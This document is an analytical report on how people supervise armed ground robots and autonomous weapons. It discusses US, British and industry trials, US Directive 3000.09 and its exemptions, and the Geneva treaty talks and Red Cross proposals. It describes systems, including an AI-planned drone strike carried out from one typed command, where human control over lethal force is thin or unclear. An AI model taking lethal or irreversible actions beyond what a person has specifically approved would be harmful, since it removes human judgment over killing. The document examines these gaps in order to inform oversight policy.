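Jason Gregory, a DARPA technical adviser, said all the movement and detection were autonomous, "but they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". This is a fairly clear case of approval before firing, since the vehicle that found something stopped and waited.

According to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish report based on the US Army's own article, the operator who approves each detection sees a cropped image of what the robot saw. Cropping saves bandwidth and directs attention to the target, but it can also remove details that would have changed the operator's mind. At the river crossing described earlier, a tight crop of the person with the long object would leave out the companion with raised hands. An operator who can call up the full image could check for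 such details if there is time.

It is also unclear which weapon the operator was approving. Campbell and Slayton say the operator chose whether to launch an explosive drone. Three of the four vehicles carried a drone, and the Army's photo captions identify the drones as single-use attack drones made by Anduril and the vehicles as made by Overland AI. But the simulated attack used a rocket, and it isn't clear from the accounts whether it was launched by one of the vehicles or by a weapon elsewhere. If it was launched from elsewhere, the robots were acting as scouts.

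The trial was the first to run the whole sequence from satellite image to vehicles on the ground. Until then the developers had tested the parts separately at company sites. OKDIARIO notes that nobody has published figures for hits, misses or response times. The Army's photographs show a mock enemy vehicle as a target, which is easier to judge than a person on foot. So the trial is good evidence that the approval step exists, but it provides little evidence of how well operators use it. DARPA planned another test for December, this time to get soldiers' opinions.

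RACER is a driving programme whose minimum goal is for vehicles to cross rough country as fast as a human driver could. After about five years of work, its software can run on any vehicle with suitable sensors and electronic controls. In October 2025, according to DARPA, Army engineers paired a heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched charge for clearing mines. A technician at Fort Knox said soldiers could mount machine guns, drones or rockets. The driving software works the same way with any of them, so the rule for firing has to come from the weapon's own controls and the soldiers' orders. A machine gun, unlike a single rocket, would also raise the question of whether permission for the first burst covers the second.

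### A rocket launcher without a crew

The US Army has tried a similar division of labour with artillery. In an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, soldiers of the 75th Field Artillery Brigade tested DeepFires, a rocket launcher with nobody in the cab. *Jedna załoga, cztery wyrzutnie. Amerykanie robotyzują artylerię* (Spider's Web, 2026), a Polish report, describes a crewed command vehicle followed by the launcher and a robotic ammunition carrier. The crew choose the target and decide to fire. In combat they could sit several kilometres from the launcher, which the enemy will try to hit first.

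Rocket artillery crews rarely see what they are shooting at and rely on a position that someone else has given them. Moving them to another vehicle therefore leaves them with about the same information for deciding whether to fire.

The soldiers tested one launcher and one ammunition carrier, but the Army eventually wants one command vehicle to control up to four launchers. The launchers could take up separate positions, receive a shared fire mission, shoot and scatter. A small crew could then fire rockets from four places at once with a single decision. A person would still select the target, but each approval would cover a whole salvo and the danger to everyone near where it lands.

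### CODiAQ, the four-legged robot

CODiAQ is an armed four-legged robot whose full name, Controller Operated Direct Action Quadruped, suggests that a person is in charge. Skyborne Technologies builds it on Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, which is shaped roughly like a large dog. The Pentagon is paying $6.5 million for 14 robots and 28 weapon modules, according to 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news site citing Interesting Engineering. The weapons include 40 mm grenade launchers and 12-gauge shotguns.

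CODiAQ walks and finds its way by itself, including up stairs. An optical unit detects targets by day or night and calculates the aim. One operator runs the whole system with a hand controller. 24 Kanal adds that the robot can work in autonomous or semi-autonomous modes, so that the operator can concentrate on the mission instead of on every step the machine takes. In context, that seems to be about walking, and it leaves open whether the robot can fire by itself.

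It has not been disclosed what one press of the controller authorises. The operator might aim and fire each round, as with the SWORDS robots in Iraq, or might mark someone on the screen and leave the robot to line up the shot and choose when to fire. Either would fit the name and the published description. The difference could matter a great deal for a shotgun inside a building, since people at that range can step behind a door, or in front of one another, in under a second.

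CODiAQ passed an independent safety check by the Army's test centre at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. A weapon must pass this kind of check before troops receive it. Passing cleared CODiAQ for operational tests and "combat evaluations" with US Special Operations Command and an unnamed foreign ally. The government's programme manager said that its users would have live-fire training in October 2026 and that the evaluation would strictly emphasise the operator's control. The later tests would have to establish how well an operator can tell whom the robot is pointing at.

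### What would a "yes" to Phantom cover?

Foundation, a San Francisco company, has described how its humanoid robot, Phantom, might ask for permission. The robot relies on its own computer, so it needs very little contact with anyone. When it needs a human decision, a person answers yes or no, and the robot then acts by itself. In an interview broadcast by BNT, Bulgaria's national television, chief executive Sankaet Pathak said that he eventually wants the robots to recognise targets and then use weapons, and that he foresees no scenario in which they bypass a human order.

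Pathak says this protects against hackers, who would have less opportunity to attack than with a robot that is always connected. That is a reasonable engineering argument, but an operator who has just noticed a mistake also cannot reach the robot while the channel is closed.

He didn't explain what the yes covers, and it could mean at least three things. In a hypothetical case some years from now, Phantom stands armed outside a house where an enemy commander is hiding.

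If the operator's approval covers only one shot, the robot needs new approval before firing again. This keeps the operator in close control, but the radio link has to work throughout the fight, and thick walls weaken the signal. A constant need for the link is hard to reconcile with a design meant to need little communication.

The operator's approval could instead cover one target. The robot goes in, looks for the commander and fires as many times as necessary. Because a person has selected the target, the robot could still count as a semi-autonomous weapon under the US definitions. But it has to recognise the commander and decide what to do about a bodyguard or a teenager who gets in the way.

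If the operator approves a whole task, such as "clear the house", the robot decides whether to fire at each person it meets. It would then count as an autonomous weapon, despite the operator's approval.

Pathak compares the arrangement with drones, which he says move by themselves but kill on a human order. The comparison favours the second reading, but it has a weakness. An exploding drone can attack only once, so its operator's approval can cover only one attack, whereas a humanoid with a rifle would still have most of its ammunition after the first.

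Foundation's use of armed humanoids is still only a plan. Tangermann (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* that the company has a $24 million Pentagon contract. Pathak told the Journal that humanoids could one day walk into a building "and go directly to the target", where an army would now drop a bomb. But he says the company has rolled out only about ten robots, some of them with the US Air Force, and the work he describes them doing in Ukraine was moving large objects. BNT reports that Foundation is concentrating on non-lethal uses for now, and Tangermann doesn't think the current Phantom looks ready to hold a gun.

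*US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Army's contest drew 103 proposals and ended with five winners, after live trials based on a small unit's combat mission. The tasks included checkpoint security, crossing gaps and fighting fires. Robert Griffin of IHMC Robotics, one of the winners, said that each of the requirements was beyond current technology. He gave the example of a robot that runs at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and keeps going for 24 hours. Phantom walks at about a seventh of that speed. Griffin was talking about robots' bodies and batteries, and a slow robot can still shoot, but his remarks are a reason to treat plans for humanoid infantry as distant.

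### One typed command

The American start-up Scout AI has already demonstrated the "whole task" kind of approval with a ground vehicle and flying drones. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs relays Wired's account of a closed military test in California. Someone typed a command, and the system carried it out with no further human intervention. A large AI model, with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), turned the command into a plan and handed parts of it to models about a tenth of that size on the vehicle and the drones. The vehicle drove to its position and released the drones, and one of them flew at an unarmed truck and blew it up.

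A person authorised the attack. The system's US class depends on whether the command was to attack that truck or any enemy vehicle in the area. If only one truck was around, the machines would behave almost identically in either case, which is a drawback of demonstrating such a system on an empty range.

At Fort Knox, the lead vehicle stopped when it found something, and a person looked at the picture. In Scout AI's demonstration, a person decided before the search began, with no picture to look at. If a family had parked beside the truck in the meantime, the software would have had to detect them and call off the strike. Collin Otis, Scout AI's technology chief, says the company designed the software to operate under defined rules of engagement. That would help with measurable rules, but a test on a lone truck doesn't show whether the software can follow rules that need judgment. Michael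 Horowitz, who thinks the US military needs to adopt AI, points out how hard it is to verify that such models will behave reliably. Scout AI expected to need at least another year of development before anyone could deploy the system.

### When the robot finds the target and something else strikes

The British Army has been using ground robots to find targets for other weapons to fire at. In Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya, two tracked robots called Gereon, made by ARX Robotics, watched approaches and supply routes ahead of the troops. They sent what they saw to ASGARD, the Army's AI-assisted network for command and targeting. New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*, which draws on ARX's material, describes this as the first time ground robots had connected directly to that network. In earlier British trials in Kenya and Estonia, ground robots had passed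 targets to weapons such as the HX-2, a drone that can circle an area before it attacks.

The robot in this arrangement is only a scout, and whoever approves the strike may be looking at a map in a headquarters and may never see the robot's camera picture. Several people and programs can share the selection of a target. For example, the robot reports a vehicle, software ranks it above other reports, and an officer accepts the top item on the list. New Atlas doesn't report who approved strikes in the British trials, or whether one approval covered a single target or several. It also doesn't describe what the HX-2 may do by itself after launch.

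The robots reportedly made the cycle of sensing, deciding and striking ten times faster. ARX has an obvious interest in that number, and New Atlas gives no actual times to check it against. As with the US Army's ATLAS project, the effect on the human decision depends on how much of the old cycle people spent deciding. If it was a tenth or less, a tenfold gain could leave that time unchanged. This is quite possible if most of the delay came from reading grid references over the radio. If it was a quarter, officers must now decide at least two and a half times faster.

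### What one approval authorises

| System | What the machine does alone | What the person does | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACER vehicles | Drive, search, detect, track | Looks at a cropped image and approves the attack | Apparently one attack on one detected target |
| DeepFires | Follows the command vehicle | Crew chooses the target and decides to fire | A fire mission; number of rockets undisclosed |
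| CODiAQ | Walks, navigates, detects targets, calculates aim | Runs the robot with a hand controller | Undisclosed |
| Phantom (plan) | Would navigate and identify targets | Would answer yes or no | Undisclosed |
| Scout AI | Plans, drives, flies, strikes | Types a command at the start | The whole task |
| Gereon with ASGARD | Watches and reports | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Even when an operator approves an attack on only one target, the robot could fire at someone else. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a man in a street, and he walks behind a wall before the robot can fire. When a man comes out at the other end, the software has to decide whether he is the same one. If it gets this right 95% of the time (an invented figure) and the man disappears from view five times, the chance that the robot has followed the right person throughout is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. In the other 23%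 of cases, it would have lost him at some point and could apply the operator's approval to somebody the operator never looked at.

An army could guard against this by making each approval expire. An operator might approve an attack on a particular man, in a particular street, for the next 30 seconds, with one burst. After that, the robot would need a new approval. It could also need one whenever it loses sight of him. Except for the man's identity, these limits are measurable, and software enforces such limits well. Getting new approvals would take time and require a link that works more than once. The approval Pathak describes has no such limits.

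## What do US rules require of the person supervising an armed robot?

US policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and when an operator does give approval, it doesn't have to expire. The main document, Directive 3000.09, defines the three official classes of weapon. Most of it concerns the people who design, test and authorise weapons, and little of it covers what an operator must do once a robot is running.

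### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgment includes deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon at all, so the rule does not necessarily require a person to give approval before the weapon fires. For example, a commander might establish that only enemy tanks are using a stretch of open ground, then send in a robot for two hours, set to destroy any tank it finds there. He has exercised judgment over the use of force even if he never sees the tanks.

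Whether the operator has exercised enough judgment depends on the word "appropriate", which the directive doesn't define. According to a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. That is partly reasonable, since a gun shooting at rockets over open sea needs less supervision than a robot in a town, but it means an operator can't look up whether he is meeting the standard. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, found the word nearly two dozen times in the short directive and thought it gave commanders too little guidance on what they have to do.

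The 2023 revision did not change the phrase. Scharre (2023), who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original directive, thinks a change would have been very significant because the United States has built its position in the UN talks around the phrase. His notes on the new text, in *NOTEWORTHY*, are a useful guide to what did change.

### What the operator's equipment has to do

The directive is more specific about the equipment. The controls must show a trained operator which actions he has to perform and which the weapon will perform by itself. They must also give clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. An operator who moved between the two robots on the road described in the first section would then know which one would shoot if he did nothing.

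The people responsible for a weapon must also be able to understand and audit its technology. The Pentagon added this requirement in 2023, after a decade in which deep learning, the technique behind most modern image recognition, had made software more capable and harder to explain. Deveraux doubts that full explanations will always be feasible and expects the Pentagon to rely more on audits after the event.

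Before a weapon enters service, the Pentagon has to test it under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The 2012 version of the directive required this testing and the related training to "ensure" that the weapon worked as expected. The current version requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls softer. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but it gives no number for those levels.

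The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. The 2012 version of this rule limited only the time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon without limits on time and geography. Deveraux reads the rule as requiring a weapon that can't contact anyone to destroy itself or return to base. But the text requires only that it end the engagement, so a ground robot could stop shooting and stay where it was.

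The 2023 text dropped the explicit rule about lost radio links, but two of its definitions still bear on the problem. An operator-supervised weapon must let its operators end an engagement even if the weapon fails, and the definition of "failure" includes jamming and degraded communications. Operators can't send a stop command over a jammed link, so a radio-controlled robot would seem to qualify as operator-supervised only if its gun stops by itself when the signal drops, much as Trophy reportedly does on unmanned vehicles. This is an inference from the wording, and Pentagon lawyers may read it differently.

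Outsiders can't easily tell how well weapons programmes carry out these duties. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

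These tenets come from a 2021 memo and have less force than a directive. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and some were surveillance or planning tools, so the survey doesn't show that anybody broke Directive 3000.09. But the directive requires monitoring after deployment too. In February 2026, the office that helps programmes apply the tenets had three of the 10 staff it was allowed to hire.

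### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials in each of two reviews, one before formal development starts and one before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

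In the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps to limits of time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and things that aren't targets. By the second review, the programme must have demonstrated the controls, the training and the weapon's reliability, and lawyers must have completed their review.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, but only if they have no mode meant for autonomous operation. An American version of the Super aEgis II would need the review even if every unit kept it set to require human approval before firing, because another setting lets the gun fire by itself. An approved weapon must be reviewed again if its software, mission, surroundings or targets change so much that the original approval no longer covers them.

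Three kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

**None of these exemptions covers weapons aimed at people.** All three apply only to "materiel targets", the military's term for equipment. The 2012 text was more explicit, excluding the selection of humans as targets, but Scharre says the substance is the same.

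But equipment often has people in it. A truck is materiel, and so were the friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. The wording protects people on foot, but not people in vehicles, from a weapon that skipped the senior review.

The 2023 revision also widened the exemptions. The old text required an exempt weapon to be in the same place as the people it protected, so somebody could walk over and shut it down by hand. The Pentagon dropped that condition and added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which, as Scharre noticed, also covers attacks that are neither fast nor massive. Suppose an armed robot escorts a convoy of driverless supply vehicles while its operator watches over a satellite link. On a plain reading, the Pentagon could, without a senior review, let the robot fire by itself at approaching vehicles, even if the operator had plenty of time to make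 the decision.

For weapons that need the review, the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of "urgent military need". The reviewing officials used to have to request a waiver together, but now any one of them can request it. A waiver removes the senior review but leaves the testing duties and the human-judgment standard in place. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver.

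Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it was unclear whether any weapon had ever been through the senior review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told the site that the new version, despite its extra detail, was probably meant as a green light, because project managers would now know how to get a weapon approved. Congress later ordered annual reports, through the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

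### Three robots under the directive

| | Fires only on command | Defends a base against drones under a veto | Patrols and attacks people under a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| US class | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Who selects the target | Operator | Machine | Machine |
| Senior review | No, if it has no autonomous mode | No | Yes, twice, unless waived |
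| Testing, controls and human judgment | Required | Required | Required |

The first robot is a hypothetical US Army machine like the Droid at the Ukrainian crossroads. Its software finds and tracks people, and the operator decides whom to shoot. The programme's staff would have to record why the robot doesn't need senior review, and do so again before it enters service. If the Army later installed a manufacturer's update that let the robot fire at people unless the operator objected, it would be turning an existing weapon into an autonomous one. That change would require the full review even if the gun itself stayed the same.

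The second robot sits inside the fence of an air base and shoots at incoming drones. It fits the first exemption because a drone is equipment, the base has people in it, and an explosive drone seconds from its target is a time-critical attack. Its supervisor could be in another building or another state. The exemption fits less well if the drone is only circling overhead with a camera, since that may not be an attack. If the robot also had a mode for engaging intruders on foot by itself, the exemption wouldn't cover that use.

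The base's robot would still have to pass ordinary safety and legal reviews, which the Pentagon wants to speed up. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that generally gives lawyers 10 days to finish their reviews once they have the information they need. The memorandum also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same weapon, configuration and use unless something material has changed. It does not change the rules on operational use.

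The directive allows the third robot if the senior officials approve it twice or the deputy secretary waives the review, even though this is the robot people usually have in mind when they say that US policy forbids killer robots. The officials would have to be convinced that the robot could be used within the rules of engagement. That would be hard in a town, because the robot would have to judge hostile intent and surrender by itself. The officials might be easier to persuade if the robot were used on a closed military strip like the one between the two Koreas.

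If the reviewing officials did approve it, the supervisor would have few duties. He would have to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive doesn't set a minimum time for using the veto or a maximum number of robots per person, and it doesn't require him to look at each target. The officials could make all of these conditions of approval, but the directive doesn't require them to.

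There is no public evidence that the United States has fielded such a robot. Just Security thinks the policy most naturally means that the military doesn't currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It knows of no reports to the contrary, but says the Pentagon has never directly confirmed this.

### "A human is always in the loop"

The directive determines which weapons need extra scrutiny. It doesn't require a human to approve every attack, though many people believe it does, as in the BBC's 2019 claim about a human finger on every trigger. Nor does it ban autonomous weapons. Lawfare describes the belief that it bans certain weapons as a widespread misperception inside and outside the Pentagon. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon thought autonomous weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups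 outside seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling them.

Official statements have encouraged the belief, including the Army's assurance during the ATLAS argument and the Pentagon's 2026 reply to Bloomberg. In that reply, which NDTV carried, an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

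That may accurately describe how the Pentagon uses AI today, but the rules allow a machine to select and strike targets under the conditions above. The claim is also true only if "AI" is defined narrowly, because the Phalanx guns on American ships have selected and fired at targets by themselves for decades. The phrase "critical operational decisions" could mean each shot or only the decision to launch the mission.

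The official was answering questions about the April 2026 targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved without publishing. The doctrine casts doubt on "always". Its new chapter on the future of targeting goes beyond AI that starts actions under human monitoring. According to NDTV, the chapter warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply those guidelines.

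The doctrine and the official's statement are compatible if one is about the future and the other about the present. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, was more candid about the future. He told a conference in Florida that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that humans would need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

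The directive still applies alongside the doctrine. A robot that selects a person and starts an attack is an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review, even if someone is monitoring it. If the monitor can't stop the robot, it doesn't count as operator-supervised.

### The update that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of the directive every year after that.

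By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, and it isn't known what the new one will require of supervisors. The Pentagon could have finished it quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but it must by law tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so a revision would probably not stay secret for long. The memorandum gives only general hints. According to AP, it calls for the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", which is compatible with either approval or a veto.

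A dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had already shown how much the directive's wording matters. Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. AP's June account describes both sides' positions but reports no court ruling on whether the label can stand.

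The directive permits fully autonomous weapons after review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, so Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit on them than any the Pentagon had accepted. The June memorandum also gives the government more leverage over suppliers. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

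### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the update was overdue, the Pentagon began reorganising to buy many more robots. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic equipment for all the services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that new commands are rare and that the last was Space Command in 2019.

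The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. A planning team called Project Agincourt is supposed to have it partly working by 1 October 2027, and a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new command of this type. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues instead that the president can create the command under existing law, but may need legislation for the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants. A Senate defence bill proposes a similar command.

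The published plans deal with money, careers and procurement, and leave the rules on who decides to fire to the directive. The Army's follow-up orders call for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles, among other things, by fiscal year 2028. As with DeepFires, the autonomy may be mostly in the driving. But any of these weapons that selects its own targets and doesn't fit an exemption will need either a waiver or two senior reviews in little more than a year.

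### Proposals for clearer rules

Deveraux thinks the directive explains how to develop an autonomous weapon but hardly covers how to use one. He wants the Pentagon to spell out what a commander must do before activating it, since in his view that is where human judgment mainly belongs. His proposal has four parts:

- **Certification:** operators would need a formal qualification, earned through classes and simulated missions, like the one for soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes.
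- **Authority:** the rank of the commander who can release a weapon would depend on the risk. A division might control weapons that hunt deep in enemy territory, and a battalion the less controversial ones.
- **Restrictions:** planners would work through a checklist that includes the permitted area, the permitted targets and how long the weapon may run without human contact.
- **Accountability:** units would have to report and investigate unintended attacks, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

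Deveraux expects the Army to need tighter limits on autonomous weapons than the other services at first, because morally ambiguous situations are most likely to arise in land warfare. He suggests that policy could forbid using the weapons against people, or against wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. The Pentagon or a commander could rule out the third robot in the table with a one-sentence restriction of this kind. But he doesn't want to confine autonomous weapons to a short list of easy targets such as tanks and air defences, which he thinks would make them much less useful. He would leave most limits to the planners of each mission.

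His checklist would give a supervisor a written record of what the robot was allowed to do, which the directive doesn't provide. The supervisor could use that record to judge whether to stop the robot. The checklist wouldn't specify how many robots one supervisor could watch or how much time he would need to intervene.

Just Security proposes keeping the directive's structure but tightening its definitions. The update would clarify what counts as a "specific target group" and cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation before any weapon fires. The directive classifies individual weapons, but in a targeting network like the British Army's, software outside the weapon may select the target. If that software picks one vehicle out of fifty and an officer accepts the suggestion after looking at it for two seconds, the missile that hits the vehicle is semi-autonomous under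 the present definitions, because the officer's acceptance counts as an operator selecting the target.

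## What do other governments and the treaty talks say about supervision?

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts from these states worked out "elements" that a future agreement might contain. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report isn't legally binding, but it is the fullest statement so far of what these governments can all accept about human supervision.

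### What the experts agreed

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the report the following week. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the report requires human judgment and control to ensure that users comply with the law of war. He added that it specifies how people exercise that control, but he didn't go through the measures.

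The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft dated 18 December, includes limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also covers timely deactivation and mentions a defined perimeter. A commander can settle most of these before the robot sets off, and software follows measurable rules like these fairly well. Only deactivation requires someone to act while the robot is running. The group kept changing the text until the last night, so the draft shows what states were discussing, not what they finally agreed.

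Some of the late changes affect supervisors directly. The July 2026 draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A supervisor who can't predict what a robot is about to do will have trouble knowing when to stop it. The final report drops those four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

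In den Bosch said that the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects, though he had softened this requirement too. On 3 September he told delegates that the new wording would only ensure that the weapon "can be understood", because an understanding is difficult to ensure, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On a plain reading, an army could meet that requirement by providing a good manual, even if the operator hasn't read it.

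Human Rights Watch reports that the final text also leaves out references to design and development. Features such as a stop button, or a gun that shuts down when the radio link fails, have to be built into a robot before it is used. An army can still refuse to use a robot without these features, but the text puts less direct pressure on whoever builds it.

### Does a stop button take a robot out of the definition?

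The expert group's June draft, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), covers weapons with components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the operator. A robot that engages targets unless its supervisor stops it still fits this description.

In den Bosch made a similar point shortly before the group adopted the report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers meant it for. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on purpose or primary function. If he is right, the Super aEgis II sentry gun would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon even when its owner has set it to wait for approval.

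He also explained that a "specific group of targets", which the text treats differently, is a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as one particular formation. If they give the machine only a category, and it works out which objects in that category to attack, the machine still meets the definition. The US directive makes much the same distinction between a particular tank formation and a type of tank.

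China has proposed a very different test. Its 2022 working paper for the talks described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently needs all five features to be unacceptable, so a manufacturer could take a robot out of the category by adding a stop button, even if the supervisor would rarely press it in time.

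The expert group's definition avoids this loophole, but a weapon that meets the definition isn't necessarily illegal. The July draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. A state could therefore agree that its robot is a lethal autonomous weapon and keep using it if it believed the robot met that standard.

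The definition may have a gap of its own. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, January 2026) reported fears that the word "identify" would narrow it. Suppose a drone identifies a group of soldiers and passes their position to a ground robot, which chooses one of them and shoots. The robot has selected and engaged a target, but its owner might argue that the drone identified it. A sensible reading would treat the drone and the robot as one system, but it would be better to make this explicit in a treaty.

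### Must a person be able to step in throughout?

The delegates disagreed about how long a person must keep control. One proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. For a supervised robot, that would come close to requiring a working link and a stop command at all times.

A delegation objected that this implied constant human control and contradicted the idea of autonomy. In another United Nations transcript, it gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, when a person would be unlikely to have time to intervene meaningfully. This is the old argument for Phalanx, and it is a good one for missiles, but it is much weaker for a robot watching people on foot, who may take a minute to cross a field. States could answer the objection by exempting missile defence instead of giving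 up the requirement for every weapon.

Before the report was adopted without a vote, Türkiye told the group that references to control and human judgment should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission limits that a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". For an armed robot, self-protection could mean shooting at someone who comes to disable it.

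### No binding rules before 2028

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed beforehand that negotiations start on a set of rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, describes how that effort fell short, with the conference agreeing only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

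The experts will now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. By September, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 70 CCW members in favour of negotiating one, according to Human Rights Watch. That is a majority, but the CCW decides by consensus.

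The conference changed nothing for people supervising armed robots this winter. The existing law of war still applies to attacks, and their own governments still decide how they must watch the robots.

### The Red Cross would ban these weapons against people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the law of war, doesn't think supervision solves the problem when the target is a person. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on developing or using lethal autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way. The wording is close to that of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, and the comparison is fair because a robot that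 shoots whoever comes near has a lot in common with a mine, even if somebody is watching through a camera.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violating the legal protections for civilians and for wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces would use the weapons, and that armed groups or criminals would get hold of them. These last two worries apply however good the supervisor is.

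The ICRC's proposed wording contains no exception for weapons whose attacks a human supervisor can veto. A careful supervisor could notice a man surrendering and stop the robot, but the robot could still kill the man if the supervisor was inattentive for a moment.

For autonomous weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary passengers. Unlike a tank, the bus may be a lawful target on one trip but not the next, even though it looks the same on both. The expert group's drafts once included a similar restriction, but it was gone by July.

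Since 2021 the ICRC has also called for limits on the duration, area and scale of use of the autonomous weapons it would allow, and for human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. The August paper asks states to keep the draft's detailed measures on human judgment and control, without repeating that list.

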